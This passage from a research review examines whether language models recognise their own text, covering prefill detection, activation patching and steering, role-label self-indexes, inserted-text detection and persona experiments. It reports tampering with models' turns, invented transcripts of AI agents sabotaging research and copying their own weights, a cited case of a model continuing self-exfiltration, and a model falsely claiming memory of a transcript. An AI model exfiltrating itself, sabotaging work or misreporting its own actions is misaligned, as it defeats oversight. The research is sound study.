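1. While reading the user's message, the model settles on a topic and leaves a trace of it in the activations for that message.
2. It writes its reply, or continues from words that someone inserted.
3. When it comes to give a verdict, it looks back at both the stored topic and the reply.
4. If they disagree, it reports a prefill.

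The model looks back through attention, the operation by which a token draws information from earlier ones. Each layer stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called the key and the value. The key determines which later tokens draw on that token, and the value is what they receive. Because these lists are stored, the researchers could swap the intention without touching the reply. They ran both prompts of a pair, then overwrote the keys and values for one user message with those from the other, which is called patching.

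In one test, the model answered "Think of a food" freely and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then replaced the entries for the user message with those from the haggis prompt, so the stored topic no longer matched the food in the reply, and the model reported a prefill. They could produce this false alarm in all eight subjects, though they had some freedom to choose when to apply the patch. Patching at the earliest point worked in only five.

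The opposite test began with "Haggis is" inserted after the open prompt. The researchers used five subjects in which short prefills reliably triggered detection, with the probability of "prefilled" between 0.56 and 0.99. When they patched in the entries from the matching specific prompt, the probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four subjects, although the inserted words were still there.

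The patch worked even when applied after the model had finished its answer and was starting to analyze it. By then the model had already processed every word of the answer, so the patch can't have changed how surprising those words had been. The model must compare its intention with the text when it judges the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* proposes a similar comparison with earlier intentions.

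The model's own explanation may not describe this process accurately. In a transcript about colors, Llama correctly reported a prefill and wrote that the first sentence seemed more poetic than its usual tone. It may have detected the prefill from a mismatch in topic and cited style because the instructions had told it to look for changes in style.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether the comparison uses the model's record of surprise. They split the effect of the patch into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a remainder. The part along those directions left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. They conclude that explicit detection and the drop in entropy rely on different mechanisms.

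This is good evidence that the patch doesn't work by carrying a surprise signal. But the patch carries a topic, so we would expect most of its content to lie outside those directions anyway. Later layers could still turn a topic mismatch into something like surprise before the model answers.

### Could it all be predictability?

Calling these effects recognition invites a simple objection. A model may be more certain on its own text because it has written itself into familiar territory. This doesn't require any representation of authorship, as a tiny invented model shows. It has two tokens, and its prediction depends only on the last one:

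| Last token | Probability of *a* next | Probability of *b* next | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 nats |
| *b* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 nats |

A program that samples from this table writes *a* about 98% of the time. The table's entropy averages 0.07 nats on that text and 0.37 nats on a text by someone who uses both letters equally often. The table can't represent who wrote a text, yet its entropy is more than five times lower on its own. Five such tables, each with low entropy after a different letter of a larger alphabet, would also reproduce the result of G. and Lindsey's five-model experiment.

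A difference in entropy still counts as implicit recognition, but if a lookup table can pass the test, passing it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A stronger claim needs evidence that the difference remains when the model's own text and other text are equally predictable, or that the network represents the text as its own and uses that representation.

Comparing chat replies with web text can't isolate the effect of authorship, because format, subject and style change too. G. and Lindsey also found that the model represents surprise along different directions in its own chat replies than in web text, but this comparison has the same problem. Post-training could create separate representations for chat that don't depend on who wrote the assistant message.

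In the five-model experiment, each reader had its lowest entropy on a different set of answers. If one model's answers had simply been easy to predict, all five readers should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The effect therefore depends on the match between reader and writer. But familiarity also produces such a match, so this experiment can't separate familiarity from recognition.

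The base model does not show the effect, which fits both accounts. Post-training might teach a model to recognize itself, or it might only make the model more confident when predicting the kind of reply it writes. Supervised fine-tuning is enough to produce the effect, which makes the second account more plausible, because a model can become confident about a style without learning that the style is its own.

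The haggis experiment is better controlled because the inserted words are the same after both prompts, so the result can't come from some words being easier to predict in themselves. But the words are more surprising after "Think of a food", and surprise raises later entropy through the first mechanism, so the result doesn't require a separate check against an intention. The late patches control for surprise in explicit verdicts, because they change the verdict while the reply and its surprise stay the same. However, that verdict is about whether a reply matches a topic. With the right patch, the model disowned text it had just written and accepted text that someone else had inserted.

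Memorized text is another exception to the idea that models claim whatever they find predictable. G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct about roughly 30 texts of each kind, including its own summaries and famous texts. It claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and the famous texts with a probability near zero, even though its entropy on the famous texts was very low. This shows that low entropy isn't enough to make the model claim a text. But a model can disclaim the Declaration of Independence because it knows who wrote it, and might still rely on predictability for texts whose author it doesn't know. The model also claimed the base model's summaries about as confidently as its own, so it may be judging whether it could have written a text rather than whether it did.

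G. also found a stronger role for entropy than the patching experiments suggest. The model again judged short summaries, and before steering, its average probability of claiming a summary was 0.85 for its own and 0.16 for human ones. G. then steered it along a direction that tracks how uncertain its upcoming predictions will be. Steering toward low entropy raised the probability to about 0.99 for both kinds of summary, and steering toward high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both.

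Most of this effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. Steering only those tokens toward low entropy raised the model's claims to have written human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary's tokens, in either direction, never made the model claim human text and stopped it from claiming its own. In Ackerman and Panickssery's smaller model, by contrast, adding the "self" direction to the tokens of a human text made the model claim it. The entropy and "self" directions therefore probably carry different information, although the models also differ.

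These results are hard to reconcile with a complete separation between entropy and explicit claims. The tasks' differences may explain the conflict. A model judging its latest reply can consult an intention stored in the same conversation, but a pasted summary has no such record, so the model must use other cues. Alternatively, low-entropy steering may make the model more likely to say "Me" in general. At both extremes of steering, it claimed or denied everything, so the steering changed its bias and left it unable to tell its own text from other text. Even without steering, no single measure of surprise or entropy that G. read from the activations correlated above about 0.58 with the claims, which suggests that several cues contribute.

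### Signatures in the activations

One direct test of the objection is whether activations contain evidence of authorship that perplexity misses. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared the two on summaries of 8,192 BBC articles. Four small models each wrote one or two sentences per article, and each then read its own summaries and the human ones. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each text, trained a linear classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing.

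| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

When the prompt, which contains the article and instructions, is included, perplexity separates the texts almost perfectly, so the success of the activations doesn't show that they track anything beyond predictability. The researchers also used nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which helps perplexity separate the texts. Without the prompt, perplexity becomes useless, as expected from the capybara example. For Ministral, the human summaries even have lower perplexity than the model's own, possibly because they were in its training data. Removing the prompt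 lowers the activations' score by at most about one point out of 100.

So the activations contain information that distinguishes the texts and that average surprise doesn't capture. This information isn't just length or punctuation, because accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when the researchers lowercased the text, removed punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length. A classifier trained on one kind of news also worked on others, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The signal was about equally strong in every layer after the first, as one would expect if much of it came from ordinary features of style.

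The classifiers had only learned to separate a model's own text from human text. Ardoin and colleagues also tested them, without retraining, on summaries by other models. The classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B separated its own model's summaries from human ones with 98.0% accuracy, and Ministral's summaries from human ones with 98.7%. It evidently classified nearly all of Ministral's text as Llama's own. The Ministral classifier was more selective, scoring 99.9% on its own model's text and 77 to 81% on text by the Llama models. Ardoin and colleagues interpret this as a partly model-specific trace, but even these lower scores imply that the classifier accepted many Llama texts as Ministral's, so most of what they call self-recognition is the detection of machine text.

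These results also provide no evidence that the models use the signal. As in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an added classifier recognized the text.

Ardoin and colleagues also gave text an artificial signature by adding a random direction to a model's activations while it wrote. This changed only 0.3% of the numbers in each list of activations. They used a different direction for each of two copies of the same model, then had the unmodified model read the texts. A trained classifier could tell from the reader's activations which copy of Llama 3.1 8B had written a text about 99% of the time. Simply choosing the direction that the activations resembled more identified the right copy for 84.6% of the texts.

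So the words alone carried a trace of the writer's internal state back into the reader's. When the text came from Ministral instead, a classifier trained on Llama's activations did little better than guessing. This isn't surprising, since a direction in one network has no fixed counterpart in another. The results suggest one way text could reveal more to the network that wrote it than to an outsider, though here the researchers had planted the signature and trained a classifier to look for it.

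## Can a model tell its own turns from words put there by others?

If a researcher types "The ferry is late again." into a model's own turn and then asks the model who wrote it, the two main studies of this situation would score the answer "I wrote it" in opposite ways. Li and colleagues count it as correct because it agrees with the role label, while Wang and colleagues count it as a miss because somebody else supplied the words. A model that always answered according to the role label would get a perfect score on the first test and detect no inserted text in the second.

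### Recognition by label

Li and colleagues prepared 150 neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens each. They placed each text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message in turn, and asked whether "you (the AI assistant)", the user or the system had written it. The text and the question stayed the same, so only the role label and any formatting that came with it could change the answer.

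Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for messages under its own label and at most 0.07 for the others. It had generated none of these messages in the conversation. Its answers matched the labels even though the labels were wrong about who wrote the messages, which shows that the model relies on the labels but not that it can recognize its own prose.

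Seven of the 25 open-weight models in the study recognized messages under their own label. The bar was low, since a model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own label than for either of the others. To find out what sets these models apart, the researchers looked for a self-index, an internal mark that separates messages under the model's own label from all others. They compared a model's activations on the same text under the three labels, using the ratio

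R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system),

where D is the distance between two sets of activations. Suppose the user and system versions of a text lie 2 units apart, and the assistant version lies 8 units from each. The ratio is then 2/8 = 0.25. The corresponding ratio for the user version is 8 divided by the average of 8 and 2, or 1.6. The version with the smallest ratio stands apart from the other two. A model counted as having a self-index if the assistant version stood apart in at least 80% of the test texts, in at least one layer beyond the first third of the network.

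Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index, including all seven that recognized their messages. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 0.004 (1,716 ways to choose seven models from the 13, divided by 480,700 ways to choose seven from all 25). This calculation treats the models as independent, although some are closely related, such as the two gpt-oss models from OpenAI. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the 80% threshold to 70% or 90%.

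The self-index affects a model's predictions even when nobody asks about authorship. In models that recognized their messages, changing a text's label from assistant to user or system changed next-token predictions about five times as much as changing it from user to system (median ratio 5.1). The ratio was 1.3 in models that had the index but didn't recognize their messages, and 0.46 in models with neither the index nor recognition. This is an implicit difference by the definition used throughout, but it depends on the label and would appear no matter who wrote the text.

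Recognition by label also depends on the form of the conversation. In the main test the message came first, which is unusual for an assistant's message. When the message instead answered a user's request, Gemma 4 31B showed both properties, though it had shown neither before. Newer training seems to matter too. Qwen3.8-27B has the index, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which share its architecture, do not. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the index forms when developers train models as agents, which have to keep their own records apart from everything else they read.

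Qwen's chat format adds an empty reasoning section to each earlier assistant message. When the researchers removed this section, the probability that Qwen claimed its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 in the mode without written reasoning, and the index disappeared from all but a few early layers. With reasoning turned on, Qwen still claimed 63% of them. In the two gpt-oss models, hiding the extra formatting tokens weakened recognition only slightly to moderately. So in the mode without reasoning, the word "assistant" in Qwen's label affects recognition much less than the empty section does.

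Li and colleagues reply that phi-4 and Granite 4.1 30B have the index even though their formats add nothing to assistant messages. This shows that the index can form without such additions, but neither model is among the seven that recognized their own messages.

The researchers compare the index to the signal a cricket's nervous system uses to suppress its response to the cricket's own chirps. The two have similar functions but different origins. The cricket's signal comes from the command to chirp, so another cricket can't trigger it. But anyone who can write an assistant message can produce the model's index, because it comes from the text of the conversation.

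### Moving the mark

Li and colleagues edited the index to test whether models use it, because a correlation between the index and recognition doesn't show that they do. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which a model's activations differed most between the assistant and user versions of the same text. They then swapped only the values along these directions.

Suppose a token's activations are (4, 7) in an assistant message and (5, 1) in a user message, and the second number belongs to the index. Removal changes (4, 7) to (4, 1), which gives the assistant message a user's index value. Installation changes (5, 1) to (5, 7), which gives the user message the assistant's index value. Neither operation changes the message's words or label.

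The table shows how often six models, one of them in two modes, answered "you". The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the share of the original gap that each edit closed.

| Model | Own label | User label | Own label, mark removed | User label, mark installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
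| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Removing the direction ended recognition in every case. Installing it worked less reliably and had almost no effect on GLM-5.3-Flash. The same edits along eight random directions changed the rate by at most 0.15. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edits hadn't simply damaged their reading.

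The first two columns also show how differently the models perform. Three claimed fewer than half of the messages under their own label. EXAONE counts as recognizing its messages although it disowned about three quarters of them.

The researchers then checked whether the mark affects behavior when nobody asks who wrote a message. They used a guessing game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter, so the model's correct reply depends on who wrote it. If the message carries the model's label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it carries the user's label, the model should guess a number.

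Without edits, MiMo and EXAONE usually acted as the setter whichever label the message carried, so the researchers left them out. Both models' recognition of messages in the direct test evidently didn't carry over to the game. The other models chose the right role every time in trial games. Each then played under two versions of the instructions, except gpt-oss-120b, which failed a control question under one of them. This left nine combinations of model, mode and instructions.

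Removing the mark from gpt-oss-120b's own announcement made the model give up the setter's role in every game. In gpt-oss-20b, removing the mark lowered the share of games in which the model acted as the setter by 53 percentage points under one version of the instructions, and installing it raised the share by 56. No edit moved a model in the wrong direction, but five of the 18 had no effect. For example, Qwen without reasoning always kept the right role after the mark was removed, although the same kind of edit had ended its explicit claims. It must have been able to work out its role from something outside the eight directions.

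These experiments are good evidence that several models use one internal mark both to answer questions about authorship and to decide how to act. They also show that this kind of recognition depends little on the text. With the mark installed, a model can identify a message as its own even if it didn't write the message and the message is labeled as the user's.

### Recognition by content

Wang and colleagues kept the label fixed and varied the words. They had GPT-5 write thousands of questions about trivial preferences, such as whether indie games are better than blockbuster games, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. Each tested model answered seven rewordings of every question. The researchers then used only the questions on which a model chose the same option all seven times, which left between 346 and 673 questions for each of eight models.

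With such trivial questions, a model is less likely to reject inserted words merely because they are out of character.

The researchers inserted text in three places:

- the beginning of the model's reasoning, which the model then continued
- the first 25 words or so of its answer, which the model also continued
- a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice

About half of the inserted texts argued against the model's usual preference, and the rest argued for it. Afterwards, the model had to say, without reasoning first, whether all its earlier words were its own. The researchers counted it as detection if the model said some were not. If its final choice abandoned the position in the inserted text, they counted that separately as resistance.

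When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 had the following results:

| Inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus flagged none of its untampered answers, so these detections probably don't come from a general tendency to say "not me". But across all the models, detecting inserted text was almost uncorrelated with resisting its influence (0.08). Opus usually continued the argument of an inserted opening, even when it later said the words weren't its own. It also often returned to its usual choice after an inserted earlier answer, while accepting that answer as genuine.

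Resistance is therefore poor evidence of recognition. Suppose Opus nearly always picks indie games. If an answer favoring blockbusters is inserted and the user asks again, Opus can pick indie games for the same reason as before, without comparing its answer to the inserted one. In line with this, Opus resisted more often when it had preferred an option more consistently, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

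The contrast was sharper on questions about ethics and power. With inserted reasoning, Opus's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. Almost none of its replies disowned the inserted words. After an inserted answer that condemned waking a child for school, Opus reversed the verdict but took responsibility for the answer, writing that its first response had been "overthinking it".

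### What gives inserted words away

In the main results, each tested model had written the inserted passages itself. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular option, then put the passage in the model's turn, under its label, in a conversation where the model was supposed to be giving its own view. When Opus called such a passage foreign, it was right that somebody had inserted the words, although the same network had generated them.

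When other models reworded the passages without changing their arguments, the Claude models flagged them much more often. For Opus, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%. The rewording had almost no effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the inserted position opposed the model's preference. For Gemini 3 Flash, rewording didn't affect detection at all.

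The opposite change, giving Opus five of its ordinary answers to imitate when it wrote the passages, had an even clearer effect. Its detection rates for the three kinds of insertion fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Opus had presumably been detecting the difference between how it writes when told to defend a position and how it writes when asked for its opinion, and imitating its ordinary answers removed most of that difference.

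Opus's explanations also mention other cues. Of the explanations for inserted reasoning, 97% mentioned an unusual structure, mostly the visible marker that opens a reasoning section. Of those for inserted openings, 57% mentioned claims that an AI shouldn't make about itself, such as having tasted a snack. The explanations may not identify what decided the verdict, because an untampered answer that the researchers print also contains the reasoning marker, yet Opus flagged no untampered answers. The percentages also depend on another model, which sorted the explanations into categories.

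The percentages also depend heavily on the question. In a comparison of prompts, Opus's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72% to 96% when it could reason before answering. For inserted earlier answers, it rose from near chance to around 70% when the question allowed reasoning or described how such insertions work. Accuracy fell when the question didn't mention tampering. The range of 9 to 35% comes from quick answers to one question. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, so the figures may not hold for later models.

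A model's silence is just as hard to interpret. The researchers rewrote the inserted passages in pirate dialect, in capital letters with many exclamation marks, and in a cute internet style full of stammers and misspellings:

| Model | Pirate | Capitals | Cute internet style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
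| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

A model doesn't need special access to its own probabilities to recognize that an assistant rarely talks like a pirate. DeepSeek V3 may have been very reluctant to disown anything in its turn. Or, as Wang and colleagues suggest, such passages may lead a model to treat the conversation as a role-play, in which case the pirate's words would be in character and the model would have no reason to report them.

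### The records of agents

In one test, models read transcripts in which an AI agent sabotaged research, copied its own parameters without permission or broke into private data. Another model had invented these episodes, but the test presented them to each model as its own past actions. Claude Opus 4.5 said 88% of the transcripts weren't its own.

The researchers couldn't measure a false positive rate for this result because they had no transcripts of Opus actually doing such things. A model that reasons "I would never do that" would disown every transcript, including a true one. Wang and colleagues note that they can't separate the two explanations. They also cite an opposite result from Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. Once that model believed it had begun to copy itself out, it usually continued, which Anthropic described as excessive deference to a past instance of itself.

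Harmless transcripts allow a fairer test because models can produce their own. Six models worked on programming tasks, carried out other agent tasks and held ordinary chats. Each then read both its own transcripts and other models' transcripts as if they were all its own, and said whether it had written them. Claude models didn't have to tell themselves apart from other Claude models. The table gives balanced accuracy for the researchers' basic question:

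| Model | Programming | Other agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 66.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% |

Opus 4.5 did no better than chance on chats, and GPT-5.2 did no better than chance on programming, which suggests that neither has a general ability to recognize its own writing. The wording of the question also changed the models' ranking. Opus 4.6 rose from 54.3% to 86.3% on programming when the question described how insertions work and what to look for. When the question didn't mention insertions, most models were close to chance.

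Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to say they had written a programming transcript if it ended in a working solution. In one case, Gemini read a transcript by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with a passing test and replied, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had no such memory. Opus 4.6, by contrast, denied writing nearly all of the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

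The testing software added another false cue. When it reloaded GPT-5.2's saved messages, it sometimes inserted hidden tags containing an identification code. The tested models received these tags, but the researchers' view of the transcripts didn't show them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly disowned one transcript, saying it wouldn't insert hidden tracking data into its replies. Removing the tags lowered its attribution rate (presumably the share of transcripts it disowned) from 0.34 to 0.10 on chats, but the rate rose slightly on programming tasks. Correct answers that rely on the tags result from a fault in the test and would disappear once it was fixed.

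### One replaced turn

Agent transcripts differ in many ways besides their author, so Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which every model read the same material. They took 198 conversations from two public collections and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. Fourteen models estimated how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the other assistant turns.

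Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.80, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76 and Opus 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5.2 reached 0.66. GPT-4o scored 0.43 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.34, so they tended to find the replacements less suspicious than the originals. This could happen if they judged a turn by how much it resembled a good assistant's reply, since the replacements were often more polished than the casual turns around them.

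The original turns didn't come from the tested models, so a high score here isn't evidence that a model recognizes its own text. A model could score well by finding the turn that fits least well with the others. Six of the tested models had also written some of the replacements, but each tested model scored about the same regardless of which model had written them. If those six had treated their own text differently, we would expect their scores to vary more depending on which model wrote the replacements.

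Models that were better at spotting the odd turn also weren't consistently better at identifying the foreign sentences in it. Opus 4.6 had an F1 of only 0.12 for identifying the sentences, while GPT-4o mini had 0.55 despite an AUROC of 0.36 for spotting the turn. The scoring may explain much of this. When the researchers replaced a whole turn, every sentence in it was foreign, so a model that listed many sentences would score well even if it had not detected the replacement.

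Finally, the researchers asked the models to continue the conversations. They collected 38,808 continuations, and each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its own. For example, in a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced one turn with an irrelevant passage about a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked about that turn, but when asked only to continue the conversation, it offered sympathetic advice about the denier and never mentioned the software.

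Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the tampering unprompted. In a conversation where the assistant had boasted of committing fraud, Opus 4.5 stopped and said that it wouldn't actually say such things. Even this remark was based on what the Assistant character would say, so it was a judgment about character as much as about authorship.

### A word the model had not chosen

A model could also check inserted words against what it was about to write. G. and Lindsey found a stored topic of this kind in Llama, and Jack Lindsey had earlier tested Claude models for something similar in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked a model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind. He then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually called it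 an accident.

He then added a direction for "bread" to the model's activations for the original sentence, before the inserted reply. To get this direction, he recorded the activations on a prompt asking the model to talk about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Claude Opus 4.1 now often described "bread" as intended and gave a made-up reason why the sentence had brought it to mind. In one case the reason was so strange that the model retracted it.

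Lindsey repeated this with 50 combinations of sentence and word and added several controls. Planting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, so the disturbance alone wasn't enough. When the model was asked whether the word was an accident, planting the right concept after the inserted word didn't work either, so the concept had to be present before the model appeared to speak. This is what we'd expect if the model checks its earlier activations to see whether it had been going to say the word. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in many of the others.

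The effect was also strongest just over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers, while other tests in which the model reported planted concepts worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for reporting on themselves instead of a general one.

A less striking explanation may be that, when asked whether it meant to say "bread", the model works out afresh which word the sentence suggests. Planting the concept of bread on the sentence could make the word seem a natural association, and the model would then accept it without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but a model can do this even if its associations with the sentence have changed. He allows for a range of possibilities between fresh calculation and a stored plan. In all of these cases, the model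 is judging whether the word fits its earlier activations, and it will accept a word it never chose if the word fits them.

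## Does recognition hold when the model plays a character?

A model can write as a pirate in one conversation and as a librarian in the next with the same parameters. The character it is playing when asked whether it wrote a text should affect its answer if it recognizes a voice, but not if it recognizes text that its network produced. G. tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by varying both the persona that wrote a text and the persona that judged it.

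The writers were 22 personas, including a professor, a teenager, a surfer, a dragon and Shakespeare, each set up with a system message of the form "You are {persona}". Each persona wrote a one-sentence summary of each of 30 news articles at a temperature of 0.7. The same 22 personas and the plain Assistant then judged the summaries. For each of the 506 judge-writer pairs, G. recorded the average probability that the judge would answer "Me" rather than "Someone else" when asked who wrote the text.

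Personas claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78, and no other judge was more likely to claim a persona's summaries than that persona was. So the model still recognizes its own text when it plays a character, but which summaries it claims depends on the character. The Assistant, for example, claims the librarian's summaries but disowns the pirate's.

Most of the remaining results reflect two groups of characters. The first centers on the Assistant and includes the librarian, professor, academic, robot, philosopher, teenager and alien. The second includes the poet, pirate, dragon, samurai, wizard, valley girl and Shakespeare. Judges often claimed text from their own group as their own, but almost never claimed text from the other group. The alien may be in the first group because a single sentence about the news leaves little room to sound like an alien.

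Some claims within the second group were very one-sided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries at 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's at only 0.30. The dragon claimed the poet's at 0.96, and the poet claimed the dragon's at 0.18. With 30 summaries per combination, the standard error is at most about 0.09, so chance can't explain differences this large. (The paper's notation is easy to misread. It writes the first result as Ev(dragon; pirate), with the writer before the judge, while its chart of the matrix has judges as rows and writers as columns. The definition of Ev and the caption of the chart agree on this reading.)

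### Voice or network

The same network wrote and judged every summary in the matrix, so "Me" is always correct if "you" in "did you write this?" means the network. If "you" means the judge's voice, the pirate is wrong to claim the dragon's summaries. The table compares the two readings and includes some additional texts that G. showed only to the Assistant. Its "similar" entries are rough judgments.

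| Judge | Text | Judge's voice? | Same network? | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Its own summaries | yes | yes | 0.85–0.88 |
| Assistant | Librarian's summaries | similar | yes | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate's summaries | no | yes | 0.05 |
| Assistant | Base model's summaries | similar | no | about as high as for its own |
| Assistant | Famous human texts | no | no | near 0 |
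| Pirate | Dragon's summaries | no | yes | 0.97 |

In every row of the table, the Assistant's answers depend on the text's voice. The Assistant also claimed far fewer of its own summaries when G. sampled them at extreme temperatures (2.5 or more), presumably because such random text no longer sounds like the Assistant. The pirate's answer is harder to explain, unless the pirate accepts anything it could plausibly have said.

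The persona matrix contains no text from other networks, so it can't measure whether the model recognizes text from its own network. The Assistant's separate test does include text from other networks, but the Assistant's claims to have written the base model's summaries are hard to reconcile with the paper's opening statement that Llama distinguishes its own text from other language models' text with very high accuracy.

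Implicit recognition depends on more than the name of the persona. When G. and Lindsey told five models to play the same pirate, and then the same scientist, each model still had its lowest entropy on text it had written itself. This may not be recognition of the network behind the character, because two models given the same instruction may have quite different ideas of how a pirate talks.

Explicit answers are also harder to interpret because "you" in the question could mean the model or the character it is playing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares talking to an AI assistant to talking to a character in a story that the model is generating. On this view, a model playing a pirate that claims to have written a pirate's summary is giving the answer that fits the story. It could give the same answer even if the network had some information about where the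 text really came from.

### What predicts the Assistant's answers

G. looked for measurements that would predict the matrix, beginning with the Assistant's judgments of the 22 personas. One was the entropy gap,

gap = H(Assistant) − H(writer).

To calculate the entropy gap, G. had the model read a persona's summary twice inside the same authorship question, first as the Assistant and then under the instruction to be the persona that had written it. The gap is the Assistant's H minus the persona's, where H is the model's average entropy over the summary's tokens. In an invented example, if H is 1.6 nats when the Assistant reads a pirate's summary and 1.0 when the pirate reads it, the gap is 0.6. The Assistant claimed the text less often when the gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 writers.

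The second measurement was the distance between two personas in activation space. G. averaged the activations at layer 5 of the model's 80 layers under each persona's instruction, then measured how far each average was from the Assistant's. This distance predicted the Assistant's claims slightly better, with a correlation of −0.88 (−0.83 elsewhere in the paper). It also had a correlation of 0.73 with the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the persona predicts its own text than the Assistant does.

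In these results, the less a persona writes like the Assistant, the less likely the Assistant is to claim the text as its own. We would expect this if the Assistant judges style, but the results don't show how it does so. It can't simply be calculating the entropy gap, because that requires the writer's entropy, and it isn't told who the writer was.

### Comparing with the Assistant

The other judges are harder to predict. G. tried three measures for them:

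- the judge's own entropy, on the idea that a persona claims whatever it finds easy to predict
- the judge's entropy minus the writer's, which extends the entropy gap to every judge
- the Assistant's entropy minus the judge's, which ignores the writer and asks how much more certain the judge is than the Assistant

The first two measures work fairly well for judges close to the Assistant. For example, the second correlates at −0.81 with the professor's claims and −0.76 with the librarian's. Both become less useful for more distinctive judges, such as the pirate and the wizard, while the comparison with the Assistant becomes more useful.

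The pirate and the dragon illustrate why. The entropies below, in nats per token, are invented, but the claim rates in the last row are G.'s results.

| | Pirate judges the dragon's text | Dragon judges the pirate's text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's entropy | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Writer's entropy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Assistant's entropy | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Judge minus writer | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Assistant minus judge | 0.7 | 0.2 |
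| Measured claim rate | 0.97 | 0.30 |

In this example, the pirate claims the dragon's text much more readily than the dragon claims the pirate's. The comparison with the Assistant can explain this asymmetry, because the pirate has a larger advantage over the Assistant on the dragon's text. The judge's own entropy and its difference from the writer's can't explain it, because each is the same in both columns. Distance in activation space can't either, because it is the same in both directions. Across the judges, the distance between judge and writer had an average correlation of only −0.26 with the judge's claims.

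The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The farther a judge was from the Assistant, the better the comparison with the Assistant predicted its claims (a correlation of 0.54) and the worse its own entropy did (−0.45). With 22 judges, these correlations have p-values of roughly 0.01 and 0.04. G. also predicted each judge's claims from a rule fitted to the other judges. The rule used the judge's own entropy for personas near the Assistant and the comparison with the Assistant for the rest. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the actual claims, and their typical error was 22% smaller than the error from always predicting the average.

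The Assistant's entropy may just measure how colorful a text is. If so, a pirate that claimed every colorful summary would seem to be comparing itself with the Assistant without doing so. Colorfulness can't be the whole explanation, because the judge's identity also matters. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries at 0.97, while the poet claimed them at 0.18. Testing the Assistant's entropy by itself would show how much the judge's entropy adds to the prediction.

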